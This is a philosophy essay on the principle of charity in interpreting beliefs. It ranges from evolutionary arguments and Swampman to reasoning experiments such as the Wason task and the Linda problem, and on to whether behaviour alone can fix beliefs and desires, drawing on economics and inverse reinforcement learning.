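If beliefs survive because they are useful, they will be mostly true only if false beliefs are usually less useful. But some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and there is a snake, it is bitten and loses 100 units of whatever matters to its survival and reproduction. If it flees and there is no snake, it loses 1 unit in time and energy. Otherwise it loses nothing. If the chance of a snake is p, the animal loses 100p on average by staying and 1 − p by fleeing. Fleeing is better when 1 − p is less than 100p, that is, when p is more than 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

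Suppose that snakes cause 20 out of every 1,000 rustles. One animal flees at every rustle. Another waits for clear signs of a snake, so it has only one false alarm but misses half the snakes.

| In 1,000 rustles | Flees every time | Waits for clear signs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 980 | 1 |
| Snakes missed | 0 | 10 |
| Times it is right about the snake | 20 | 989 |
| Total cost | 980 | 1,001 |

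If we say that an animal believes there is a snake whenever it flees, and believes there is none whenever it stays, then the first animal is wrong 98 per cent of the time and the second is nearly always right. The first animal still does slightly better than the second.

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) uses experiments by John Garcia and his colleagues to support his objection to Dennett that natural selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided that flavour. In other laboratories, this happened even when the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. The rats didn't start avoiding the cage they had eaten in, or food pellets of a particular size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more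 likely to avoid the less familiar one than the one they had eaten last.

The rats behaved as though they believed that anything with that flavour would make them very ill. This was false, because the radiation had made them ill. Stich suspects that the same way of learning usually misleads wild rats too, since many of their illnesses probably come from viruses and bacteria that aren't carried by food. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), Stich also argues more generally against judging a way of thinking by whether it leads to truth.

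Richard Feldman replies that Stich hasn't established the interpretations of the experiments he relies on. But Feldman also rejects the argument that we must be rational because we evolved. He thinks that selection need not favour reliable ways of forming beliefs, and that even if they would be an advantage, it doesn't follow that we have them. William Roche and Elliott Sober likewise show that organisms that take risks in what they believe can be fitter than those that don't.

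One way to defend the link with truth is to deny that the fleeing animal believes there is a snake. It may think there is only a small chance of one, and run because running takes little effort. Dokic and Engel give the example of someone who thinks rain is as likely as not, and stays at home to avoid a wet picnic. If it stays dry, we can't say she falsely believed it would rain. They hold that Ramsey's principle applies only to full beliefs, which we are ready to call simply true or false, and a rat that leaves its food may not have a full belief about poison.

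This seems right for many cases, but an interpreter could use it to excuse almost any mistake. If every false alarm becomes a true belief that there *might* be a snake, the animal can hardly ever be wrong. To tell whether the animal was just being careful or believed there was a snake, she can look at what else it does. If it runs a few steps, looks back and returns to its food, it was probably just being careful. If it abandons its nest and stays away for a week, it more plausibly believed there was a snake.

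Millikan could accept that most of the alarms are false. Fleeing is useful only when there is a snake, so the alarm is about snakes however often it is wrong. Success would still determine what the belief is about, but it would not ensure that most beliefs of that kind are true.

When it flees, the animal also relies on many other beliefs, such as roughly where the noise came from, where its burrow is and whether there is a tree in the way. Either kind of mistake about the tree would harm the animal, since it would run into a tree it had missed or lose time going round one that wasn't there. The argument from success therefore supports charity more strongly where both kinds of mistake are harmful than where one kind does almost no harm. An interpreter has more reason to expect the animal to be right about the tree than about the snake.

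### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and concluded that he has no thoughts at all. Most teleosemanticists agree, because Swampman has no ancestors and no past in which he could have learned anything. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that teleosemantic theories are controversial partly because they imply that an organism's history affects what it is thinking now.

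To many people it seems obvious that Swampman has beliefs. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that Millikan and Papineau give this reaction little weight because they regard their theories as claims about what beliefs turn out to be, not as definitions of the everyday word "belief". On that view, our judgements about an event that will never happen are poor evidence against the theories. Lalor adds that we trust the saying that whatever looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck only because anything else is so unlikely to do all three.

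Lalor also explains the teleosemanticists' reasoning with the example of a man who has a heart attack just as a duplicate of him appears. The man's heart is failing because it isn't doing what natural selection favoured hearts for doing. The duplicate clutches his chest in the same way, but his heart has no history, so there is nothing it is supposed to do and nothing wrong with it. By the same reasoning, nothing in his head could represent the world wrongly, and therefore nothing could represent it rightly either. This is hard to accept about the heart, though, because anyone who saw the duplicate collapse would call an ambulance for him too.

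Some philosophers think Swampman could acquire beliefs by learning, as Dretske's account might suggest. Millikan and Karen Neander think he could acquire only replicas of beliefs, because learning depends on simpler perceptual states that get their content from evolution. Lalor thinks that a history is necessary but can be extremely short. Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears, and he starts to wave his hand at it. He will keep waving only if the fly is still there. Within moments, the state that controls his hand persists because of the fly, and Lalor holds that the state is now about the fly. On his view, if something moved Swampman to a different planet every instant, before he had finished looking at anything, Swampman would have no thoughts.

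On success semantics without the history, Swampman has beliefs as soon as he exists. Whyte's formula requires only that his states *would* combine to cause actions that fulfil his desires under certain conditions, and he meets this requirement because he has all of Davidson's dispositions. Dokic and Engel can say the same, because they hold that the conditions for success are facts about the time of the action.

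An interpreter who met Swampman could not tell him from Davidson, and would do equally well if she treated him as a believer. A hiker who saw him walk round a bog on the moor would rightly expect him to avoid the next one. But she would be wrong if she explained this by his or his ancestors' past encounters with bogs, because he has never stepped in one and has no ancestors.

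## Charity as an ordinary hypothesis that evidence can overturn

The hiker on the moor could test her assumption that the shepherd knows where the bogs are. If he kept sinking knee-deep into them, she would stop taking his detours as signs of soft ground. Some philosophers and psychologists think charity can always be tested in this way. They think we have learned from experience that people are mostly right and sensible, and that we could also learn from it where they aren't.

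Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, call a thought or action rational if it meets the best standards we now have. They distinguish three kinds of charity. In translation, an interpreter avoids making speakers contradict themselves or say absurd things. In matters of inference, she avoids finding that people break the rules of logic or statistics, and in matters of choice, that they break the rules of good decision-making. She can apply each kind more or less strictly:

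1. Don't take it for granted that people are irrational.
2. Don't give the view that they are irrational a head start.
3. Don't call them irrational without evidence of what they are doing instead of following the rules.
4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett think the first two rules are too weak to be useful and the last two too strong. They defend the third.

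### Swamp light and Hegel

Quine thought that a linguist who hears a flat contradiction has probably mistranslated "and" or "not". Thagard and Nisbett reply that thousands of ordinary sentences may already support her translation of these words, which makes it at least as plausible that the speaker is being inconsistent on this one subject. Such an inconsistency need not disrupt the rest of a person's thinking. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but nobody draws every conclusion that their beliefs allow.

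One of their examples is that the Nuer reportedly say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. This isn't very convincing, because an English speaker might say that ice is water but not that water is ice. Hegel is a better example. He wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, using the ordinary German words for "and" and "not", and the context shows that he meant to challenge the law of non-contradiction. A translator who removed the contradiction would hide Hegel's opinion from readers.

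Thagard and Nisbett also claim that we can understand a people's belief about swamp light without supposing that any of their belief system is true, which seems to go too far. A translator could hardly find out which word means "swamp light" unless the speakers could usually recognise swamp light when they saw it. Thagard and Nisbett cite the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that an interpreter can start by seeing which objects people are dealing with. But an interpreter who sees a man staring at a light learns only what his belief is about, and still has to find out what he believes about it.

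### Two hospitals

Their case is strongest for inference. In one experiment, psychologists described two hospitals, one averaging 15 births a day and the other 45. Subjects thought that days with an unusual proportion of boys were no more likely at the smaller hospital, but they are much more likely there. If boys and girls are equally common, at least 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 30 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 12 per cent of days at the large one.

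A psychologist who could never call people irrational would have to blame their wrong answers on some interference, such as tiredness or distraction. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that it is simpler to assume that people reason soundly but are sometimes disrupted, just as linguists assume that speakers know their grammar but make slips. Thagard and Nisbett answer that people repeat the same mistakes, and that a theory that needs a new explanation each time soon becomes more complicated than one on which people follow a rough rule that works for some problems and fails for others. They add that nearly all speakers of a language know its grammar, whereas students differ widely in how well they reason about chance, and improve with teaching. If psychologists had to assume that everyone already reasoned well, they would have no reason to look for better ways to teach reasoning.

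Thagard and Nisbett are more cautious about choice, because some unnoticed desire could justify almost any action. Someone who bets badly may simply enjoy betting. Thagard and Nisbett ask only that whoever offers this explanation have other evidence that the bettor enjoys it.

Davidson could accept most of this, since he required only that people be largely rational, and we can't say that someone got the hospital question wrong unless she understood it. But Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality, and the experiments count against treating that assumption as more than a starting point.

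### Four cards

The third rule requires an account of what people are doing when they go wrong, which can be hard to get. The best-known case is the card task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Ludwig used a version of it to defend Davidson. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) describes a version in which the cards show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule.

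Ragni and colleagues combined 228 experiments. Some used letters and numbers, some everyday rules (such as one about how people travel to different places), and others rules about what people may do (such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 19). The table gives percentages of the people who made one of the four standard choices.

| Cards chosen | Letters and numbers | Everyday rules | Rules about what people may do |
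|---|---|---|---|
| D only, or its equivalent | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| D and 3 | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19 | 29 | 64 |

A charitable interpreter can say, as Ludwig did, that many subjects thought the rule also worked in reverse, so that a 3 must have a D behind it. But anyone who understood it that way should turn over all four cards, since any of them could then break the rule. In one experiment with 351 people, 99 chose the equivalent of the D and the 3, and only 19 chose all four. So even on this reading, most of the people it is meant to excuse still made a mistake.

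Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a better defence in 1994. They argued that people choose the cards likely to be most informative, given how common things are in ordinary life. To find out whether swimming in a certain lake gives people a rash, you would question swimmers and people with rashes, not the thousands of people whose skin is fine. This is a sensible way to investigate a lake, but the task concerns only the four cards on the table.

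Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task, and call this an embarrassment. They ruled out several that treat people as deciding about each card separately. For each experiment, they ran 10,000 simulations in which imaginary subjects chose each card independently, at the same rate as the real subjects. The real choices were more predictable. In experiments with letters and numbers, their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, averaged 1.32 bits, compared with 1.42 in the simulations. People therefore seem to choose cards in combination. The best-fitting theory holds that people without insight into the task choose only cards that the rule mentions, while others also look for cards that could falsify the rule. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) describes a later version in which intuition produces the first kind of choice and deliberation produces the second.

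Thagard and Nisbett wanted this kind of account, so by their standard we may call the common choices mistakes. The beer rule shows that most people can look for counterexamples, although the task is slightly different because subjects look for people who might be breaking a rule instead of testing whether the rule is true. Still, an interpreter would be wrong to conclude from people's choices in the letters-and-numbers version that they don't understand "if".

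### Linda

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe a woman called Linda, 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

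Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. If five of every hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. In general, for any A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). But most people ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, and 85 per cent did so when they compared only these two statements, according to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011).

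Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how probable each description of Linda is by how well she fits it. They asked another 88 students how closely she resembled the typical member of each group, and 85 per cent ranked feminist bank tellers below feminists but above bank tellers. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit Linda better, even though the longer description is less likely to be true.

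Lee (2006) points out that a subject has to interpret a question before answering it, so her answer depends on her interpretation as well as her reasoning. For instance, she might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman gave some people a list that included "bank teller" but not "feminist bank teller", and gave others the reverse. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that among 86 subjects, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. People whose list left out the feminist bank teller had less reason to take "bank teller" in the narrower sense, so this misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But nobody in this version ranked both statements, so no individual broke the rule.

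Subjects might also have taken "probable" to mean something like "believable". This explanation is less plausible for the doctoral students in decision science whom Tversky and Kahneman tested. They had taken advanced courses in probability, but as a group they too ranked the feminist bank teller higher. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when people chose between bets, where the payment doesn't depend on what anyone means by "probable".

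The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that many such errors disappear if the question is about frequencies, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. An experimenter might ask how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. If people then answer correctly, they may have misunderstood "probable" before, or counting may have reminded them that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. To find out which, the experimenter could point out this fact to people who got the original question wrong. Those who had misunderstood should say they were answering a different question, and those who had reasoned badly should take back their answer.

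### Explicable, not rational

Thagard and Nisbett still require special evidence for calling people irrational but not for calling them rational. In *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, Henderson (1987) removes this difference. He argues that an interpreter needs charity only to prepare a first, provisional translation. At that stage she has no other way to match words with things, and if the speaker seems to talk nonsense, she has probably mistranslated him.

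Once she has a translation that mostly works, she should follow what Henderson calls the *principle of explicability* and attribute the beliefs and mistakes she can best explain, given what she knows about how people think. Toadvine, in *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability*, points out that unexpectedly good reasoning then needs explaining as much as bad reasoning. If her translation has the shepherd instantly giving the right answer about the two hospitals, she should be as suspicious as if it had him contradicting himself about his sheep.

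The principle of humanity often gives the same result, since we can easily imagine making many common mistakes. But a statistician may find the hospital question so obvious that she can't imagine getting it wrong. If she imagines herself in the subject's place, she will attribute the right answer to him, whereas following Henderson would lead her to look up what people usually say.

The interpreter relies on a psychology that psychologists developed by interpreting people. Henderson argues that it doesn't simply confirm itself, because there is still plenty of behaviour it can't explain. A more serious limitation is that the interpreter needs a psychology of the kind of creature she is interpreting. Without one, she can't get past the first stage, where she relies on charity.

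### What people actually assume

People may interpret others charitably whether or not they ought to. Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024), in *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, had 232 people read short dialogues containing weak or fallacious arguments. Some rated how convinced they were, from 0 to 100, and others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be. The averages were almost the same, at 46.13 and 47.00. But the word "should" makes this result hard to interpret, because you can think someone ought to be unmoved by a bad argument and still expect it to convince him.

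In their second experiment, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people in Britain about two politicians, one of them Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. On average, people rated his trustworthiness at 24 out of 100 and guessed that a staunch supporter would rate it at 76. They then rated an economic policy he had backed at 51 and guessed that the supporter would rate it at 81. A formula for how people should revise their beliefs, given how far they trust a source, predicted 47 and 72. People seemed to think that the supporter reasoned much as they did, but from a different starting point, which is close to Lewis's version of charity. The researchers didn't ask whether it was reasonable to trust Sunak that much.

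Babies seem to expect sensible behaviour before they can talk. In an experiment by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues, reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), infants watched a small circle on a screen jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Sometimes the small circle went straight to the large one, and sometimes it jumped as before, over nothing. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants in a control group, who had earlier seen the circle jump with nothing in its way, looked equally long at both movements, so the first group didn't look longer just because the jump was more interesting to watch.

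This method relies on infants looking longer at what they don't expect (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). Later studies have found similar results. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when a character reached its goal in a needlessly difficult way, and 8.1 seconds when it took the easy way. Infants also seem to assume that a character has a reason for odd behavior. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner, 2018) describes an experiment in which an object jumped while passing behind a screen, and infants inferred that the screen was hiding a barrier.

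In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) doubt that infants attribute beliefs. An infant needs only to see where the circle ends up and what is in its way, and to expect it to take the best available route. This stops working when someone acts on a false belief, because their action makes no sense given the real situation. Csibra and Gergely suggest that older children can attribute to that person a belief about a situation that isn't real, and so keep assuming that people act sensibly. If so, children first attribute beliefs to keep seeing people as rational. That would explain why charity comes naturally to us, but it wouldn't show that the people we interpret are rational.

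### The priest and the deacon

Adults also attribute beliefs for purposes other than making sense of people. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) imagines a Catholic parishioner who says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing" but goes to mass every Sunday, recites the creed and never misses a parish barbecue. Her deacon and priest disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection, though they agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon says she doesn't, because a believer would accept what the Church teaches without so many questions. The priest says she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief.

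Curry argues that neither the priest nor the deacon need be mistaken. He cites research suggesting that people from different cultures learn to think about beliefs differently, and that people have more detailed ideas of what members of their own group believe than of what outsiders believe. We also attribute beliefs to predict what people will do, to judge them, to keep them in line and to look good in front of our friends. Davidson's standard for a correct attribution was intelligibility, and Dennett's was successful prediction. Curry sees no reason why either standard should settle every case. He concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection by the priest's standard but not by the deacon's, and that no further fact determines which of them is right.

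His evidence shows that people use many standards, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. Davidson's claim was about what makes an attribution correct, and people could be bad at applying the right standard. The parishioner is also an unusually mixed case. If she went to the cupboard for a hymn book, the priest and the deacon would agree that she thought there was one in it. Curry accepts that people usually agree about what others believe, partly because we teach one another to think and behave in similar ways.

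### Do we owe people charity?

Judging people, one of the purposes Curry mentions, raises the separate possibility that we should interpret people charitably because it would be wrong not to. In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree gives the example of Anna and Bill, whose child commits a terrible crime. Their neighbours wrong them by assuming that they must have been bad parents. The couple lose their friends and have to move away, but an investigation later finds that they were loving and competent, and couldn't reasonably have known what their child was planning.

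Aquinas argued that we should put the best interpretation on anything doubtful about a person, because it is worse to punish the innocent than to let off the guilty. He accepted that we would make more mistakes this way. So even if he is right about how to treat people, his argument gives no reason to think charitable interpretations are usually true.

Charity about people's reasoning can also make us less charitable about their motives. Thagard and Nisbett point out that if we assume everyone reasons well, we will tend to think that people who harm us are acting selfishly, when they may only have made a mistake.

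Flowerree objects that the moral argument considers only the person we are interpreting. When a woman accuses a powerful man of assault, we can't interpret both charitably. If we give him the benefit of the doubt, we have to decide that she is lying, confused or mistaken, and if he is guilty he may go on to harm others. Flowerree expects people to be most charitable to the powerful, because accusing them is riskier. She thinks we should consider everyone our interpretation could affect, and learn more about the lives of people with less power than we have. This is harder to follow than a rule to think the best of people, because we first have to work out who might be harmed and how badly. But it would let a student who suspects that a professor's compliments aren't innocent take her suspicion seriously.

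## Whether behaviour can fix beliefs without charity

If an interpreter could work out what people believe just by watching what they do, she wouldn't need charity, even as a first guess to test later. The belief-desire circle suggests that she can't, because she has to infer both beliefs and desires from the same actions. A case with numbers shows why careful observation doesn't rule out strange interpretations, such as the earlier one in which a woman opens a drawer to make it rain in Peru.

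### Two drawers

A landlady keeps a jar of coffee in one of two kitchen drawers. Each morning her lodger opens one of them, and on 80 mornings out of 100 he opens the left one. Let q be his credence that the coffee is on the left, which is how likely he thinks this is on a scale from 0 to 1. Let U be the value he places on finding coffee, and let finding none be worth 0. Opening the left drawer then has an expected utility of qU, and opening the right drawer has (1 − q)U. The difference is

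D = qU − (1 − q)U = U(2q − 1)

If he always chose the better option, he would open the same drawer every morning. People waver, so models of choice usually make the better option more likely but not certain. Under the most common rule, which economists call logit and computer scientists call softmax, he opens the left drawer with probability

1/(1 + e^−D)

This is 50 per cent when D is 0, 80 per cent when D is about 1.39, and approaches 100 per cent as D grows. The interpreter can therefore work out D from what the lodger does, but many combinations of belief and desire give the same D.

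| His credence that the coffee is on the left (q) | The value he places on coffee (U) | How often he opens the left drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.54 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 80% |
| 0.55 | 13.86 | 80% |
| 0.45 | −13.86 | 80% |
| 0.25 | −2.77 | 80% |

A lodger who likes coffee (U = 2.77) and is fairly sure it is on the left (q = 0.75) behaves exactly like one who dislikes it just as much (U = −2.77) and is fairly sure it is on the right (q = 0.25).

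Now suppose that every evening he sees the landlady put the jar in the left drawer, though she sometimes moves it later. If the interpreter assumes that he believes what he saw, q must be more than 0.5, so U is positive, which means he likes coffee. If the interpreter also thinks 0.75 is a sensible credence, given how often the landlady moves the jar, she can calculate that U is 2.77.

She can't replace this assumption by watching for longer. Suppose the landlady starts putting the jar in the right drawer, and the lodger now opens the left one on only 20 mornings out of 100. This fits both a coffee lover who thinks the jar is probably on the right and a coffee hater who thinks it is probably on the left. The coffee hater must regularly believe the opposite of what he sees.

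She learns more by giving him a new option, such as a cupboard that never has coffee in it. With three options, the softmax rule makes the probability of each proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. The coffee lover opens the left drawer, the right drawer and the cupboard on about 73, 18 and 9 per cent of mornings. The coffee hater opens the cupboard on about 62 per cent of mornings. But she can tell the two apart this way only if the lodger knows that the cupboard has no coffee. Otherwise, the coffee lover's choices also fit someone who hates coffee even more (U = −4.16) and thinks there are 10 chances in 18 that the coffee is in the cupboard, 7 that it is in the right drawer and 1 that it is in the left.

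### What economists assume

Economists face this problem whenever they use people's choices to estimate what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' methods with those of computer scientists who write programs that infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In both fields, choices reveal only how much better one option seems than another. By Rawat and Rust's count, if a person faces 10 possible situations with 3 actions in each, it takes 20 numbers to describe their behaviour but 321 to describe the beliefs and desires behind it.

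A common way to fill the gap is to assume *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is an extreme form of charity, since it requires people to be right even about how likely things are. Another is to assume that we know what people want. Rawat and Rust mention researchers who studied professional tennis players and assigned a value of 1 to winning a game and 0 to losing. After placing some further limits on what the players might believe, the researchers could work out how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

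The same method would work on the lodger if we knew he wanted money. The landlady could offer him £1 for finding the jar on the left and a larger sum for finding it on the right. If he switches to the right drawer once that sum passes £3, his credence that the jar is on the left is 0.75, because 0.75 × £1 = 0.25 × £3. The calculation works whether or not this belief is true, but it also assumes that he values each pound equally and believes the landlady will pay.

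*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) likewise finds that people's choices can in principle reveal even their mistaken beliefs. The result depends on a model of how much people decide to learn before choosing, so an interpreter who uses it has to assume that people choose as the model describes.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among all possible actions are consistent enough, they determine both how probable he thinks things are and how much he values each outcome. This seemed to show that an interpreter needs much less charity. *General agents contain world models* (2025) objects that Savage needs a complete ranking of actions, whereas behaviour shows only which one comes first, and that most current AI systems don't meet his standards of rationality. Savage's proof also assumes that the agent knows what each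 action would lead to in each circumstance, which is the kind of assumption the interpreter had to make about the cupboard.

### Any behaviour, any desire

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an interpreter can infer about a person without assuming that he is rational. They suppose that she already knows his whole *policy*, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching him. She then tries to split the policy into two parts. The *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number that represents how much he wants it. The *planner*, p, turns these wants into actions, whether rationally or not. A pair of p and R fits the policy if applying p to R produces it.

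Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. Their one-line proof uses a possible planner that ignores the reward function and so produces the same policy whatever the person wants.

One would expect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, to rule this planner out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair that fits could be:

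- The person wants nothing, and his planner produces his policy anyway.
- The person wants only to do whatever he in fact does in each situation, and his planner picks the action he wants most at that moment.
- The person wants to avoid whatever he in fact does, and his planner picks the action he wants least.

These pairs are simple because each adds only a few lines to a description of the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because anyone with the pair can easily calculate the policy.

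A fourth pair is more troubling. Take the correct planner and reward function, and put a minus sign in front of each. The new planner treats every reward as its opposite, so the two signs cancel out and the behaviour stays the same:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This pair is only slightly longer than the correct one, but if it were true, the person would hate everything he actually likes and be consistently bad at getting what he wants.

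All this assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

To show that Occam's razor would choose an absurd pair, they also need the sensible pair to be more complicated, which they offer as a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify exactly how biased people are. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and no one has found a simple recipe for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

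The main reply is that a sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest one that fits. Each absurd pair includes the whole policy, and the shortest way to describe a policy may be to state what the person really wants and how he thinks, then calculate his behaviour from that. Each absurd pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines. Dennett's observation that mentioning beliefs makes descriptions of behaviour much shorter gives this some support. Physicists also don't give up on simplicity just because someone could propose a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

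This reply is a good answer to the three absurd pairs, since Armstrong and Mindermann haven't shown that those pairs are simpler than the sensible one. It is less convincing against the reversed pair. Two extra minus signs are a weak basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates coffee, and it isn't always obvious which pair has them. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house that only four tens could beat. She may want his money, and think from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he does have them. In this hand the two desires are exact opposites, but neither looks like an artificial reversal of the other.

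We could find out by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But to say she knows them, we have to assume she believes what she sees. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it concerns which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

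This is close to Davidson's claim that charity is forced on us, and like his argument, it doesn't show that the assumption is true. The assumption also doesn't have to be about belief. She could assume that the lodger likes coffee on the grounds that most lodgers do. Those who treat charity as an ordinary hypothesis can still say that evidence might overturn it in particular cases, but nothing a person does can count as evidence against it without other assumptions about him.

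### Asking the lodger

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the result from desires to beliefs and biases, and argues that it also applies to what people say and write, since that is more behaviour. On this argument, the landlady couldn't settle the matter by asking the lodger whether he likes coffee. Even an interpreter who had read everything anyone ever wrote could treat it all as the speech of a dishonest politician, chosen for its effects and not because it is true.

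Armstrong thinks the task may still be possible. A programmer might label a few examples of beliefs, desires and biases, and a program might use them to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, from which it would learn much more. But these categories may be too hard to tell apart from a few examples. Armstrong thinks, for instance, that the bias behind the social security experiment is very similar to a matter of taste. If the examples aren't enough, the program would do well on cases like them and make large mistakes on others.

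The landlady is in a better position than the program because she already speaks the lodger's language and knows what people are like. If he says he loves coffee, she would need a special reason to think he was lying. He could still hate coffee and lie about it consistently, but to believe this she would have to suppose that he also lies about tea, breakfast and why he came downstairs.

### Donuts and false beliefs

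*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much an interpreter can infer from very little behaviour once she has made some assumptions. Its computer model takes the route someone walks to lunch across a small grid of streets and calculates how probable various combinations of desires, beliefs and weaknesses are, given that route.

The weakness they studied is a preference for immediate rewards. The model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Someone with this preference may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A *naive* person doesn't foresee that on day 30 he will want the $100 instead, whereas a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

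In one episode, a diner sets off by the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, comes to a donut store on the way and goes in. He looks like a naive person giving in to temptation, because he could have gone to a nearer branch if he had wanted a donut all along. In another episode, a diner takes a longer route to the cafe that doesn't pass this store, and looks like a sophisticated person avoiding temptation.

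Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

1. They told 120 people that the diner knew the area, and had already shown them two trips on which he went to the cafe. People rated several explanations of one of the two episodes from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the first episode and to avoiding it for the second.
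2. They asked 31 people to explain the first episode and 40 to explain the second, without saying what the diner knew or showing any earlier trips. In the second episode, a noodle shop on his route was closed. Many people now mentioned false beliefs, for example that he had set out for noodles because he thought the shop was open. For each episode, the model and the people agreed on which three kinds of explanation were best.
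3. They showed 50 people three trips, on which the diner chose donuts twice and the cafe once. Of these people, 54 per cent thought he preferred the cafe. The model gave this a probability of 59 per cent.

The noodle shop presents the same problem as the drawers. If the diner was confident that the shop was open, his route makes most sense if he also badly wanted noodles. If he thought it was closed, his route is no evidence of how much he likes them. The model assigns a probability to each combination of belief and desire rather than selecting one.

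The 54 per cent in the third result has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly split. But an interpreter who only counted the trips would have said that the diner preferred donuts, and about half of the people didn't say that.

Evans and colleagues could infer so much because they built a kind of charity into the model. Its diners may start with false beliefs, but they revise them sensibly when they see something new, and they are never more likely to choose an option because it is worse. This is close to Lewis's charity, and it excludes the lodger who believes the opposite of what he sees. The diners were also imaginary, so nobody could check what they wanted. The experiments suggest that people make assumptions similar to the model's, but not that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted to find a better standard than human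 judgement.

### Rabbits, Rome and emeralds

Charity can settle whether the lodger likes coffee, but Quine and Davidson thought it would leave other questions open. Quine argued that "gavagai" could refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, because whenever one is in view, so is the other. The linguist can't rule out either meaning by pointing to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The speaker would say yes in both cases, because the phrase the linguist takes to mean "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

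The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Davidson. Suppose that "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and that "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. An interpreter can't use charity to choose between this reading and the usual one, because the speaker is right on both.

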